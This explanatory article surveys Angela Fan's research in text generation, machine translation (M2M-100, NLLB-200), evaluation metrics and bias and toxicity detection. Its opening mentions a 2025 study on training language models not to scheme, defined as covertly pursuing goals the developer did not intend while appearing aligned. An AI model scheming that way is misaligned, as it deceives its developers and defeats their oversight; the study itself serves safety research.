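# Angela Fan: from text generation and translation to training AI models not to scheme

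## Fan's career and early work on generating long text

Angela Fan is a researcher in natural language processing, the study of software that reads and writes human language. She did most of her published work in teams at Meta, called Facebook until 2021, on text generation and machine translation. This work includes No Language Left Behind, a translation project covering 200 languages, and Llama 2, a language model from 2023. In 2025 she also co-authored a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research on training models not to scheme. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend while appearing aligned.

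Fan took a bachelor's degree in statistics at Harvard and worked as a research engineer before her doctorate, according to *Angela Fan*, a short biography from the AMLD conference. By 2018 she was publishing from Facebook AI Research. She defended her thesis, *Text Generation with and without Retrieval*, at the University of Lorraine in Nancy, France, on 30 October 2021, with Claire Gardent, Antoine Bordes and Chloé Braud as supervisors. In 2024 she was a program chair of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to its *Organizers* page, she worked at Meta on translating text and speech, then on large language models.

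The evidence for her move to OpenAI is second-hand. Times of Oman's *OpenAI snaps up top talent from Tesla, xAI, and Meta* (2025), an agency story of 10 July, names Fan as one of four hires for OpenAI's scaling team, which manages the hardware, software and data centres used to train models. The story relays another outlet's report of an internal message from Greg Brockman, an OpenAI cofounder, and does not give Fan's job title or starting date. The *Angela Fan* page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists her as twelfth of nineteen authors on the scheming paper but does not give their affiliations.

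### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate procedure picks one word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Fan offers the autosuggest on a phone as the everyday example. The probability of a whole text is the product of the single steps:

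P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The usual score for such a model is perplexity, which measures its average uncertainty per word on text it was not trained on. Lower is better. A perplexity of 40 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 40 equally likely words.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Each layer updates its representation of a word by mixing in information from other words. Weights known as attention set how much each word contributes, and they depend on the words themselves, so the representation of a pronoun can include information from a name that appeared many sentences earlier.

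Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, for instance so that a model that continues web pages answers questions instead. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a rule or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model needs no example answers to copy. Fan's systems from 2018 and 2019 learned by imitating human text, and reinforcement learning became important only in her later work.

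### Writing a premise before the story

A model that picks one word at a time has no explicit plan and tends to drift off topic over several paragraphs. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) split the task between two models. The first writes a premise of a sentence or so, and the second uses that premise as a fixed reference while writing the story.

Training the story-writing model required many premises paired with stories. The team found them on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post premises, called prompts, and others reply with stories. The team took three years of posts, removed bot messages, deleted posts and stories under 30 words, and was left with 303,358 pairs. The average prompt has 28 words and the average story has 734, which makes the stories far longer than the single sentences used to train most translation systems.

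The model that wrote the stories was a convolutional network, which processes a whole text in parallel but uses only a limited window of text around each word. Because the stories were long, the team added attention over everything the model had already written. Different parts of the attention mechanism worked at different scales, with one covering every earlier word, another every second word, and another every third. These additions lowered perplexity on the test stories from 45.54 to 37.94.

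A harder problem was that the stories barely depended on the prompts. Predicting a word from its neighbours is much easier than learning the loose connection between a premise and a story, so training improved grammar more than relevance to the prompt. The team addressed this with model fusion. They trained one network in the normal way and froze it, then trained a new network with access to the frozen one's internal states. A gate, computed from both networks, set how much of each to use at every word. Since the frozen network already produced fluent prose, the new one could improve the result mainly by learning the missing link to the prompt. For a story on the prompt "Gates of Hell", the gate drew mostly on the new network for words related to the prompt and on the frozen one for generic words.

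The fused model had a perplexity of 36.56, only slightly better than the 36.93 of a plain ensemble of two networks with slightly more parameters in total. Its advantage was clearer in tests of how relevant the stories were to their prompts. In one test, human judges had to match three generated stories to their shuffled prompts, and they did so significantly better with the fused model's stories.

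To test the premise-first method, Fan and colleagues ran a blind comparison of 400 pairs of stories, with five judges for each pair. Judges preferred the story written from a generated premise to the one from a language model working without a premise 67.32% of the time. However, the generated stories were 150 words long, about a fifth of the average human story in the data, so judges saw little of the long-range coherence the method was meant to produce. The fused story model also had 255 million parameters, about twice as many as the language models among the baselines, so the premise may not explain the whole preference.

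### Choosing the next word

The story paper's most widely adopted contribution was arguably its method of picking words. The standard procedure in translation was beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one it finds. For stories, it produced short, generic passages and phrases copied from the training set. Drawing at random from all the model's probabilities instead let in too many odd words. The story vocabulary held 104,960 words, and although nearly all of them are very unlikely at any given point, together they come up often enough to derail a text. After an odd word, the model has to continue from a kind of mistake that was absent from its training.

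Top-k sampling is a compromise between the two. It cuts the list to the k most likely words, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one at random. The team used k = 10. The invented example below has five possible words after "The knight opened the" and uses k = 3.

| Next word | Model's probability | Kept when k = 3 | Rescaled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.40 | yes | 0.50 |
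| gate | 0.25 | yes | 0.31 |
| letter | 0.15 | yes | 0.19 |
| window | 0.12 | no | 0 |
| spoon | 0.08 | no | 0 |

The three surviving probabilities add up to 0.80, so the program divides each by 0.80. To draw a word, it takes a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 gives "door", one from there to 0.81 gives "gate", and the rest give "letter". A draw of 0.62 extends the text to "The knight opened the gate", and the model computes a new table for the next word. With k = 1 the program always takes the top word, and with k equal to the size of the vocabulary it samples from all the words.

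Top-k sampling became common within about a year. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019), which compared the fused story model with the general-purpose language model GPT-2, lists top-k as a primary way to generate open-ended text.

The later objection is that one value of k cannot suit every context. After "once upon a", a model might give "time" a probability of 0.96 and four other words 0.01 each. Keeping three words then includes two that hardly belong. In another context, five words might be almost equally likely, at 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, and keeping only three discards 37% of the probability for no good reason. Nucleus sampling instead fixes a share of probability, p, and keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, it keeps one word after "once upon a", three in the knight example and four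 in the nearly even case. Someone still has to choose p, and a low value makes text dull in much the same way as a low k.

### Giving the user control and the model a source

Sampling determines how predictable a text is, but it doesn't let the user choose what kind of text the model writes. Fan also worked on controllable summarization, in which the user sets properties of a summary such as its length or style. A common way to do this is to label each training example with the property, such as the length of its human-written summary. The model learns to associate each label with summaries that have that property, and the user then supplies the label for the summary they want.

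Martin, Fan and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to simplifying sentences in *MUSS*, a system that lets users adjust the length of the output and the difficulty of its vocabulary. Few collections of simplified sentences exist outside English, so the team trained the system on paraphrases mined from the web. On English, French and Spanish tests, it came close to or beat the best earlier systems trained on labelled simplifications.

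Fluent and well-controlled text can still be false. Fan wrote in her thesis, "A pre-requisite to writing well is knowing what to write." Half of the thesis deals with retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and uses the results to write. *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a 2019 conference paper by six authors including Fan, applied this to conversation. In such knowledge-grounded dialogue, the system looks up Wikipedia passages relevant to the chat and bases its reply on them, while an ordinary chatbot relies only on what it learned in training. Fan's later dialogue system, described in the thesis, also retrieved similar remarks from its training conversations to help phrase its replies.

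### Answering questions at length

Retrieval is harder for questions that no single sentence can answer. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large dataset for long-form question answering, in which a system reads web documents and writes an explanation of a paragraph or more. The name comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", whose users explain things in language a small child could supposedly follow. One of the questions is how jellyfish function without brains.

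The dataset has 272,000 questions, each with the forum's top-voted reply as its reference answer. Replies average 130 words, compared with about 14 in MS MARCO, a dataset built from search-engine queries, and three in SQuAD, a widely used reading test. For every question, the team retrieved 100 web pages and condensed them into a support document of about 858 words, using the sentences most similar to the question and the sentences next to them. In the 500 examples the team checked by hand, the support document contained the full answer in 65% of cases and something relevant in 92%.

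The main automatic score was ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between an output and the reference answer. The best system, a transformer trained on several related tasks at once, reached 28.9 on the single-word version, compared with 23.5 for a system that copied sentences from the support document. But in direct comparisons, people preferred the human answer to the best model's in over 86% of cases. The model's reply on jellyfish shows why, as it includes the sentence "The nervous system is made up of neurons, neurons, nerves, etc."

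A standard model given only the question scored 28.3 on ROUGE, and so did the same type of model when it was also given the support document. Either the second model did not use the document or ROUGE did not reflect its use. In both cases, ROUGE was a poor guide to whether an answer was based on its sources. Fan and colleagues acknowledged that questions have many valid answers and defended ROUGE only as a way to rank related models.

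Later work also found problems with the reference answers. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) points out that forum users wrote their replies independently, and that researchers only later paired the replies with Wikipedia passages. (The pairing came from KILT, a benchmark Fan also co-authored.) The evaluation therefore compares a system that answers faithfully from its documents with a person who may never have seen them. Around 10% of the ELI5 answers also reject an assumption in the question, which makes them awkward targets for a model trained to explain, even though they are good replies to a confused question.

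Human judgement is an alternative, but it also has problems. For *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), researchers interviewed their annotators, most of them computer science graduate students, about comparing ELI5 answers. The annotators often did not know the subject well enough to tell whether an answer was correct. They spent about two minutes on each pair and struggled most when an answer was partly right and then contradicted or repeated itself. This casts some doubt on the correctness ratings in the 2019 study. When its crowdworkers could reply "I don't know", they did so only around 8% of the time, which may reflect their confidence more than their knowledge. The 86% preference for human answers is more reliable, since readers can notice repetition and confused writing without knowing the subject.

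All these scores are now outdated. General-purpose chat models, trained on far more text and then fine-tuned to follow instructions, have replaced models specialised for writing stories or answering questions. Evaluation has also shifted towards large collections of human preferences, such as *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026).

### Cutting a large model down

While these projects made outputs longer, the models that produced them were getting bigger and more expensive to run. A team that wanted both a large model for accuracy and a small one for a phone would ordinarily train each separately. In their 2019 paper *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Edouard Grave and Armand Joulin introduced LayerDrop, which uses structured dropout to get both from a single training run.

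LayerDrop extends dropout, which switches off individual units of a network at random during training so that no unit relies too heavily on another, to entire layers. If a transformer has 16 layers and each has a 20% chance of being skipped, an average training step uses about 13 of them, in a different combination each time. The network can still run because each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so skipping a layer passes the input along unchanged. Over many steps, the layers learn to work without any particular neighbour. After training, an engineer can remove every other layer, for example, and use the remaining eight as a smaller, faster model. The same cut would probably damage a conventionally trained transformer far more, because it was never trained with layers missing.

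## Translating between hundreds of languages

LayerDrop was also used in M2M-100, a much larger transformer that translates directly between any two of 100 languages. Most earlier multilingual systems learned mainly from sentence pairs with English on one side, because most existing translations involve English. But Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* that many people need other language pairs, such as Kazakh to Russian in Kazakhstan or Hindi to Tamil in India.

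A system trained only on pairs that include English can translate Hindi into Tamil by going through English. Errors in the first translation carry over to the second, and some information is lost. For example, French *tu* and *vous* both become "you", which doesn't show whether a German translation should use *du* or *Sie*. Translating directly usually gives even worse results, because the system wasn't trained on any Hindi–Tamil examples.

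### Choosing which pairs to mine

With 100 languages there are 9,900 translation directions, counting Hindi to Tamil and Tamil to Hindi separately. Few human translations exist for most of them, so the team mined the web, searching large collections of text in two languages for sentences that happen to match in meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. It is trained to place translations close together, so a program can look for nearby points and treat their sentences as pairs.

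Comparing every language with every other would have taken too much computing, so the team sorted the languages into 14 groups, mostly by family but partly by geography and culture, and mined all pairs within each group. They also chose one to three bridge languages per group, usually those with the most text. Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, for instance, were the bridges for one group of 12. The team mined the 26 bridge languages against one another and all 100 languages against English. This left out pairs such as Icelandic and Chinese, which would have produced little text. The mining produced 7.5 billion sentence pairs covering 2,200 translation directions.

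### How BLEU scores a translation

The standard automatic score for translation is BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with a human reference translation. It takes the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference (p₁), then the same share for runs of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄), and combines them:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

B penalizes output shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. Suppose the reference is "The knight opened the gate at dawn" and a system writes "The knight opened the door at dawn". Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six two-word runs, two of the five three-word runs and one of the four four-word runs. The one different word lowers the score from 100 to 49, and a good synonym would lower it just as much. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of this harshness, but it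 still measures wording more than meaning.

On about 2,500 test directions without English, a model trained on the mined data averaged 15.9 BLEU. The same model trained only on pairs that included English scored 5.7 when it translated directly and 10.4 when it went through English. The paper's headline gain of more than 10 points is over direct translation. The 5.5-point gain over going through English is the fairer measure, because anyone using the older kind of system would translate that way. Scores for translation into and out of English hardly changed.

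Some of the gain came from longer training on a larger dataset. When Fan and colleagues stopped both models after the same number of training steps, the lead over translating through English was 4.3 points. The gains also varied widely between language pairs. Czech to Slovak rose from 9.5 with an English-centric model to 28.1, while Afrikaans to Zulu rose from 0.3 to 3.6, still too low to be of much use.

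Volunteers rated translations for accuracy of meaning, scoring 50 in each of 20 translation directions that didn't involve English. Most directions averaged between 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10. French to Wolof, a language of Senegal, scored lowest, probably because the team had found too little Wolof text. The paper's contribution note lists Fan under data mining, model scaling, model and experimental design, and writing.

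### From 100 languages to 200

In a later Stanford CS25 lecture, *No Language Left Behind*, Fan said the next project started from a simple request to double the number of languages that translation systems covered. They covered roughly 100, while hundreds more had millions of speakers. She added that the goal was not merely to say a system supports many languages. M2M-100 had already shown that a count of languages means little without a stated quality for each, since Zulu was one of its 100.

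Speakers said much the same in the interviews that began *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022). The team interviewed 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages, for an hour and a half on average. Low-resource languages have little digital text to train on, however many people speak them. The team counted a language as low-resource if it had fewer than one million publicly available sentence pairs with any other language on the project's list. A Bhojpuri speaker said that correcting a commercial system's output took longer than translating by hand. Another did not expect perfection and only wanted something reasonably usable. Most of those interviewed were immigrants in the United States and Europe, and 17 worked in technology, so their views may differ from those of people who stayed in their home regions.

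The final list had 204 entries, 150 of them low-resource. Some languages, such as Kashmiri, appear twice because people write them in two scripts. The team left out languages that are mainly oral or lack a written standard. It also left out those with very few speakers, because it did not feel it understood their needs and risks well enough. According to the contribution note, Fan was "research and project lead" and provided research direction for the entire project.

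### A test set and a starter set

To measure translation quality, the team needed the same text in every language. FLORES-200 consists of 3,001 English sentences from 842 articles on Wikimedia sites for news, travel and children's books, with professional translations into all the other languages. An earlier version, FLORES-101, covered half as many languages.

Translators and a separate group of reviewers first agreed on matters such as spelling, script and how to treat borrowed words, which have never been standardised in many of these languages. The translators then translated 200 sentences, received detailed comments and adjusted their approach before starting the full set. At the end, reviewers checked a fifth of the sentences. If the quality score was below 90%, the work could go back for correction and another check. Each language took 119 days on average, and the slowest took 287.

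A test set can't also be used for training, because a model could memorise the answers. For 39 languages with almost no good public translations, the team therefore commissioned NLLB-Seed, a set of about 6,000 sentences from English Wikipedia translated into each language. These translations did not go through the same human review as the test set, but they were mainly useful as a reliable start for the automatic tools that would find more text.

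### Finding the right language on the web

Web pages rarely come with a trustworthy language label, and even a low rate of labelling errors can ruin the data for a low-resource language. The team's cleaned collection included 21.5 billion English sentences. If a program mislabelled 0.1% of them as a single low-resource language, that language's data would gain 21.5 million English sentences, while the median low-resource language had only 4.4 million sentences in total.

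The team's language identifier adds up the evidence that fragments of two to five characters give for each language. English made up 10.1% of its training data, while Minangkabau in Latin script, an Indonesian language, made up only 0.06%. To reduce the imbalance, the team drew sentences from each language in proportion to its share raised to the power 0.3. This meant English sentences came up about five times as often as Minangkabau ones, instead of 168 times as often.

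On the clean sentences of FLORES-200, the identifier scored about 96 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed sentences and false alarms. On a harder set of web sentences, it scored 79 across the languages it shared with CLD3, a widely available tool, which scored 64. Some of the remaining confusion is unavoidable. For example, two varieties of Twi, a language of Ghana, share entire sentences, so either label can be right.

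### Teaching new languages to an existing encoder

Mining for more languages also required a better encoder. Retraining a single encoder each time the team added languages would have taken a lot of computation. It would also have moved all the points, so the team would have had to process its 21.5 billion English sentences again. Instead, the team kept an existing encoder as a teacher and trained smaller student encoders, each for one language or a few related ones. A student receives a sentence in its language, the teacher receives the English translation, and training pulls the student's point towards the teacher's. Because the teacher does not change, every student uses the same space.

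The team trained student encoders for 148 languages. For some of the languages that the old encoder nominally covered, the new encoders cut the average error rate from 61% to 0.91% on a test of matching sentences to their English translations.

Distance alone is an unreliable guide to translation, because some sentences, such as a bland greeting, lie close to a great many others. The mining score therefore compares the similarity of two sentences with how similar each is to its nearest neighbours in the other language:

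score(x, y) = similarity of x and y ÷ average similarity of x and y to their four nearest neighbours

The team kept pairs that scored at least 1.06. In a made-up example, two sentences with a similarity of 0.84 and a neighbour average of 0.80 score 1.05, so the program drops them. It keeps a pair with a similarity of only 0.72 and a neighbour average of 0.60, which scores 1.20 because it stands out more from the alternatives.

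This produced 761 million pairs with English and 302 million between other languages. To measure what mining added, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained simple translation systems with and without the mined pairs. Sundanese to English improved from 1.5 to 28.5 BLEU, and Javanese to English from 11.1 to 31.2. But Fijian gained nothing, and Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, had too little text online for useful mining. For two creole languages, scores differed greatly with the amount of text the team found. Papiamento had 28 million sentences and its system scored 40.9, while Kabuverdianu had 227,000 and its system scored 4.9. Some of the mined pairs probably contain older systems' mistakes, because the web includes machine translations.

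### A model with many experts

When a single model translates 200 languages, training on related languages improves translation for each of them, but unrelated languages compete for the same parameters. M2M-100 dealt with this partly by giving predefined groups of languages their own layers. NLLB-200, the largest model of the new project, has 54.5 billion parameters and uses a sparse mixture of experts, learning during training which experts to use for each token.

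In an ordinary transformer layer, each word's representation passes through one shared feed-forward network. In some layers of NLLB-200, there are many such networks, called experts. A small gating network scores all of them for each word and picks the top two, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the gate:

output(x) = g₁ × E₁(x) + g₂ × E₂(x)

Here x is the word's representation, E₁ and E₂ are the two chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are their weights. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one word. An extra term in the training loss discourages the gate from sending every word to the same few experts. The team examined a trained model and found that languages of the same family tended to use similar experts in the last layers before the output.

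The added capacity caused problems for the languages the project most wanted to help. A model can keep improving on French for a long time because there is so much training data. Kikongo, a language of Central Africa, has so few sentences that training repeats them many times, and a large model starts to overfit, memorising them and getting worse on new text. In a trial on 53 languages, the first version with experts scored just under 30 on chrF++, a measure of overlap in characters and words, when translating from English into very low-resource languages (those with under 100,000 sentence pairs). A comparable ordinary transformer did better, scoring 31.6.

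One remedy, expert output masking, resembles LayerDrop. It blanks out one or both of the chosen experts for a random share of words during training, so that the model cannot rely on a particular expert having memorised the answer. On the same very low-resource directions, ordinary dropout raised the score to 32.5 and masking raised it to 33.4. Gating dropout, an existing method that randomly interferes with the routing of words, reached 33.0.

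The other remedy was to introduce the pairs prone to overfitting later in training. The team first trained a model on all the pairs and noted when each began to overfit. In a run of 100,000 steps, English–French would then be present from the start. If a small pair like English–Kikongo had begun to overfit after about 20,000 steps, it would join at step 80,000. The small pair would get roughly as much training as it could use, and English–French would still train for the full run.

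In the small trial, late introduction helped the model with ordinary dropout but slightly hurt the one with masking. With all 200 languages, combining late introduction and masking worked better. The figures below are chrF++ scores from the later journal article, *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024).

| Training method | English into high-resource | English into very low-resource | High-resource into English | Very low-resource into English |
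|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 54.3 | 39.0 | 64.0 | 52.5 |
| With late introduction | 54.7 | 39.5 | 64.5 | 55.4 |
| With late introduction and masking | 52.9 | 41.2 | 61.4 | 56.4 |

Masking improved translation for the weakest languages but made it somewhat worse for the strongest. That's a reasonable tradeoff for a project with these aims, though someone who only translates between English and French would be better off without masking.

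### What the 44% improvement measures

The project's best-known result is an average improvement of 44% in BLEU over the previous state of the art, Microsoft's multilingual model DeltaLM. The comparison covers the 101 languages of FLORES-101 and uses spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text in every language with the same program.

| Directions | DeltaLM | NLLB-200 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
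| English into other languages | 26.6 | 34.0 | 28% |
| Other languages into English | 33.2 | 41.2 | 24% |
| Between other languages | 16.4 | 23.7 | 45% |
| All | 16.7 | 24.0 | 44% |

About 98% of the directions do not involve English, so they almost entirely determine the average. They also had the lowest scores to begin with, so a gain of 7 points is a large percentage increase. The comparison covers only 101 languages, which do not include the ones the project added. A 44% higher BLEU score also does not mean that the translations are 44% better, because BLEU scores are not proportional to translation quality.

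For the human evaluation, bilingual raters scored translations in 55 directions from 1 to 5, giving meaning more weight than fluency. Every rater also scored a shared set of English sentences, which the team used to adjust for differences in strictness. The average score was 4.26. Of the 55 directions, 38 scored above 4, which the team considered high quality, and nearly all scored above 3, the threshold for an acceptable translation. These ratings are better evidence of usefulness than BLEU, but they cover only 55 of more than 40,000 directions. For the rest, the evidence comes from automatic scores. These agreed fairly well with the human scores across the directions tested, with a rank correlation of 0.71 for spBLEU, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

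Four months after its release, NLLB-200 was the third most used translation engine among Wikipedia editors, with 3.8% of published translations. Editors deleted 0.13% of the articles translated with it, the lowest rate of any engine. The team released the models, data and code for non-commercial use, along with word lists for detecting toxic output.

### Disputes over the scores

Soon after the release in July 2022, one critic praised the project but called its evaluation deeply flawed and its claims misleading, arguing that the same methods could produce even higher scores. According to Slator, Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino had already criticised the field's preference for BLEU over all other automatic scores after reviewing 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020.

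BLEU scores are only comparable if everyone splits the text the same way. In the knight example, suppose a program splits "opened" into two pieces, "open" and "ed". Seven of eight pieces now match, and more of the longer runs match too. The score rises from 49 to 59, although the translation has not changed. Comparing one system's score from an older paper with a newly computed score for another can therefore show an improvement that does not exist.

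The 44% comparison is less affected by this problem because both figures are spBLEU. However, the team took DeltaLM's scores from a public leaderboard, and spBLEU has two versions, one built for 101 languages and one for 200. Costa-jussà and colleagues report only minor differences between the versions on the languages they share. If so, the choice of version is unlikely to explain a lead of 7.3 points.

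Criticism of the test set itself is harder to answer. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a paper on FLORES+, the successor to FLORES-200, found that just copying names from the source sentence earns a noticeable BLEU score. News and travel writing contains many names of people and places, and many languages that share a script spell them alike. The paper also reports that models trained on high-quality, natural text did poorly on FLORES+ but improved markedly on a test closer to what speakers would use. A high FLORES score may therefore partly reflect skill at translating English encyclopaedic and news prose. The paper recommends source texts with fewer names and less cultural bias.

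The NLLB team had acknowledged part of this, noting that text from English Wikipedia reflects what English-language editors find relevant and that human translations can be awkward or overly literal. Its reviewers also found that unnatural phrasing was among the most common errors in FLORES-200, often because translators borrowed vocabulary and grammar from a dominant neighbouring language. The 90% standard therefore allows for some faults in the references, and a system that writes more natural sentences than the reference will lose points.

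### Low-resource translation and general-purpose models

Systems built only for translation now compete with general-purpose language models, which can translate because their training text includes many languages. An early comparison, *ChatGPT MT* (2023), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found ChatGPT competitive for high-resource languages but not for low-resource ones. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how 2026 models would do. The study also scored translations with spBLEU and left out newer scoring models that correlate better with human judgement, because they do not support many low-resource languages.

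NLLB has remained useful. In 2025, researchers used it to translate four common language-understanding tests into 198 languages, so that they could evaluate other models in languages where no human translation of the tests existed. Translation errors can affect the results, so if a model fails a question in Kikongo, the researchers have to find out whether it doesn't understand the language or NLLB mistranslated the question.

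General-purpose models also depend on written text, so the shortage that limited mining for Tamasheq and Kabuverdianu affects them too. They can draw on related languages, as NLLB did, and they don't need every example to be a translated pair. It is hard to tell from FLORES scores alone how much this helps, particularly since two of the three parts of FLORES have been public since 2022 and may be in the models' training data.

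## Bias, toxicity and safety training before 2025

Before 2025, Fan worked on three kinds of harm that ordinary quality scores miss: profanity added in translation, gender bias in generated text, and unsafe answers from a chatbot. BLEU, for example, deducts about as much for a good synonym as for an obscenity in the same place. In the Stanford lecture, Fan described a translation system that turned a Covid message telling people to wash their hands into advice to hold hands. The three harms concern the content of a model's output and, unlike scheming, can occur without the model concealing anything.

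### Profanity that was not in the original

Added toxicity means that a translation contains toxic words with no counterpart in the source. Costa-jussà and colleagues wanted to catch translations that add profanity to a harmless sentence, but not to remove toxicity that was already in the source, since a faithful translation should preserve it.

A translation system can add an offensive word by mistranslating a word in the source or by inventing one. To tell these apart, the team estimated how much each output word depended on the source sentence and how much on the translation written so far. The system translated a Wolof sentence about biological clocks into an English remark about "self-absorbed idiots". The source contributed only 35% to the word "idiots", which suggests that the system had stopped following it. In a Northern Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur's claw, the source contributed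 68% to the word "penis", so the system probably mistranslated a real word.

To find such errors at scale, the team built a list of toxic words and short phrases for each of 200 languages. The lists cover profanity, common insults, hate speech, bullying, pornographic terms and body parts associated with sex. Professional translators worked from an English list with notes on meaning, grammar and register. They added inflected forms, replaced ambiguous words with less ambiguous phrases, and could suggest about 40 items with no direct English equivalent. The lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143. Heavily inflected languages need more entries. The Czech list, for example, has 2,534.

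The detector matches only whole words or phrases, so "bass" does not count as "ass". It then compares the source text with its translation. If only the translation contains a listed item, the detector flags possible added toxicity. If both contain one, the toxicity probably came from the source, although the detector cannot determine whether the system translated it correctly.

The team tested the lists on English comments that already had toxicity labels. No comparable test existed for most of the 200 languages, so the team used NLLB-200 to translate the comments. The table shows the results when one listed item was enough to flag a sentence.

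| Language | Toxic sentences found | Flagged sentences that were toxic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71% | 63% |
| French | 64% | 60% |
| Average across languages with reasonably good translations | 23% | 56% |

A detector that misses about three-quarters of toxic sentences cannot show that a system's output is free of toxic language. Some of the misses may come from the test itself, because translation can soften an insult until it is no longer toxic. The detector also had trouble separating words in several Indian scripts.

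When the English detector required two listed items, it was right 88% of the time but found only 20% of toxic sentences. That trade-off made sense for cleaning training data, where a false alarm discards a good sentence pair. The team had found that many suspicious pairs were not translations of each other, and a model trained on them could learn to add profanity. So they dropped pairs in which one side had several more toxic items than the other.

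In trials, the number of toxic items in English-to-Samoan output fell from 33 to 22. It hardly changed for English to Twi (138 to 136) and rose for English to Venetian (14 to 22). Translation quality held steady or improved in all ten directions tested. The trials used other filters along with the toxicity filter, so they do not isolate its effect.

### Why insults are hard to list

Many insults are ordinary words, such as the names of animals, that become offensive only in context. Slurs are even harder to deal with because they depend on the groups and history of a particular society. Fan said in the lecture that slurs and insults do not really generalise across cultures.

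The way the team built the lists added bias. Almost all the first drafts were translations from English, mostly American English. Some translators felt obliged to supply an equivalent for every entry, even when their language had none. An insult with no English equivalent reached the list only if a translator thought to suggest it. Fewer translators were also available for low-resource languages, so a list could reflect one person's view of what is offensive.

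In some countries, writing down toxic language may have consequences for translators, so the team warned them about the content and let them refuse the work. Costa-jussà and colleagues also acknowledged that others could use the lists for surveillance or to suppress speech.

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) applied the lists to 164 languages, and people checked both flagged and unflagged sentences. In languages with more toxic output, the toxicity was more concentrated in translations that depended little on the source, which is consistent with systems often adding toxicity that the source doesn't contain.

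More recent work relies less on word lists. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces OmniTOX, a trained classifier meant for 1,600 languages. A classifier can in principle recognise an insult that contains no listed word. After training on only English and Spanish, OmniTOX averaged 0.82 across 30 test languages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, 30 languages are a small sample of 1,600.

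### Biographies written from thin evidence

Some bias comes from missing information, and word lists can't detect it. Wikipedia has far more biographies of men than of women, and volunteers trying to change this often find too little online to cite. In *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, Fan and Gardent (2022) built a system to draft biographies and measured how well it worked when little evidence was available.

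The system starts with a person's name and occupations and writes one section at a time:

1. It searches a large archive of web pages, leaving out Wikipedia itself, and selects about 40 sentences that best match the name, occupations and section heading. A search for "Career" can therefore return different evidence from one for "Personal Life".
2. A transformer writes the section from those sentences. It also has access to its internal states from the previous section, which helps it avoid repetition.
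3. The system lists the web pages that supplied the sentences as citations, then generates the heading of the next section and starts again.

The citations show which pages the system retrieved. They do not guarantee that those pages support every sentence.

Fan and Gardent trained the system on 677,085 biographies and tested it on a new set of 1,527 about women. The web results contained 39.8% of the wording in biographies in general and 24.9% of the wording in the women's set. The quality scores below are ROUGE-L, which rewards long word sequences shared with the real article. The simple writer received the first 1,000 words of search results without any selection.

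| Biographies | Simple writer | Full system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 19.0 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| Women | 17.4 | 19.3 | 1.9 |
| Women in science | 18.2 | 19.7 | 1.5 |
| Women in Asia | 16.7 | 18.4 | 1.7 |
| Women in Africa | 16.4 | 17.3 | 0.9 |

Scores were lowest for women in Africa, and the full system also helped them least, as one would expect if there was less to retrieve. But comparing the general set with the women's set does not isolate the effect of evidence. The general set includes both men and women, the women's set contains only articles that Wikipedia editors had rated highly, and the real articles in the two sets differ in length.

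Fan and Gardent tried to reduce the gap by fine-tuning on other women's biographies that also had little evidence. The score rose slightly, from 16.7 to 17.3 for women in Asia and from 16.4 to 16.8 for women in Africa. The starting scores match the simple writer's, so it is unclear which system they fine-tuned.

Unsupported claims were a larger problem. Annotators compared 100 generated sections with the real articles and found that 68% of the generated information was absent from them. They could verify only 17% of that extra material in the web evidence. They counted a whole sentence as unsupported if it contained one unsupported detail, which is a strict standard but one that an encyclopaedia needs. Fan and Gardent hoped the method would eventually give human editors a first draft, but advised against deploying any text generator on Wikipedia at the time.

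### Gender in dialogue

A model can also exaggerate a bias in its training data. In *Queens are Powerful too* (2019), Dinan, Fan and colleagues studied conversations that crowdworkers had written for a fantasy game. In these conversations, 73% of gendered words were male. Even when the only gendered words in the human reply were female, nearly 78% of the gendered words in the model's reply were male. One of the model's replies read "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

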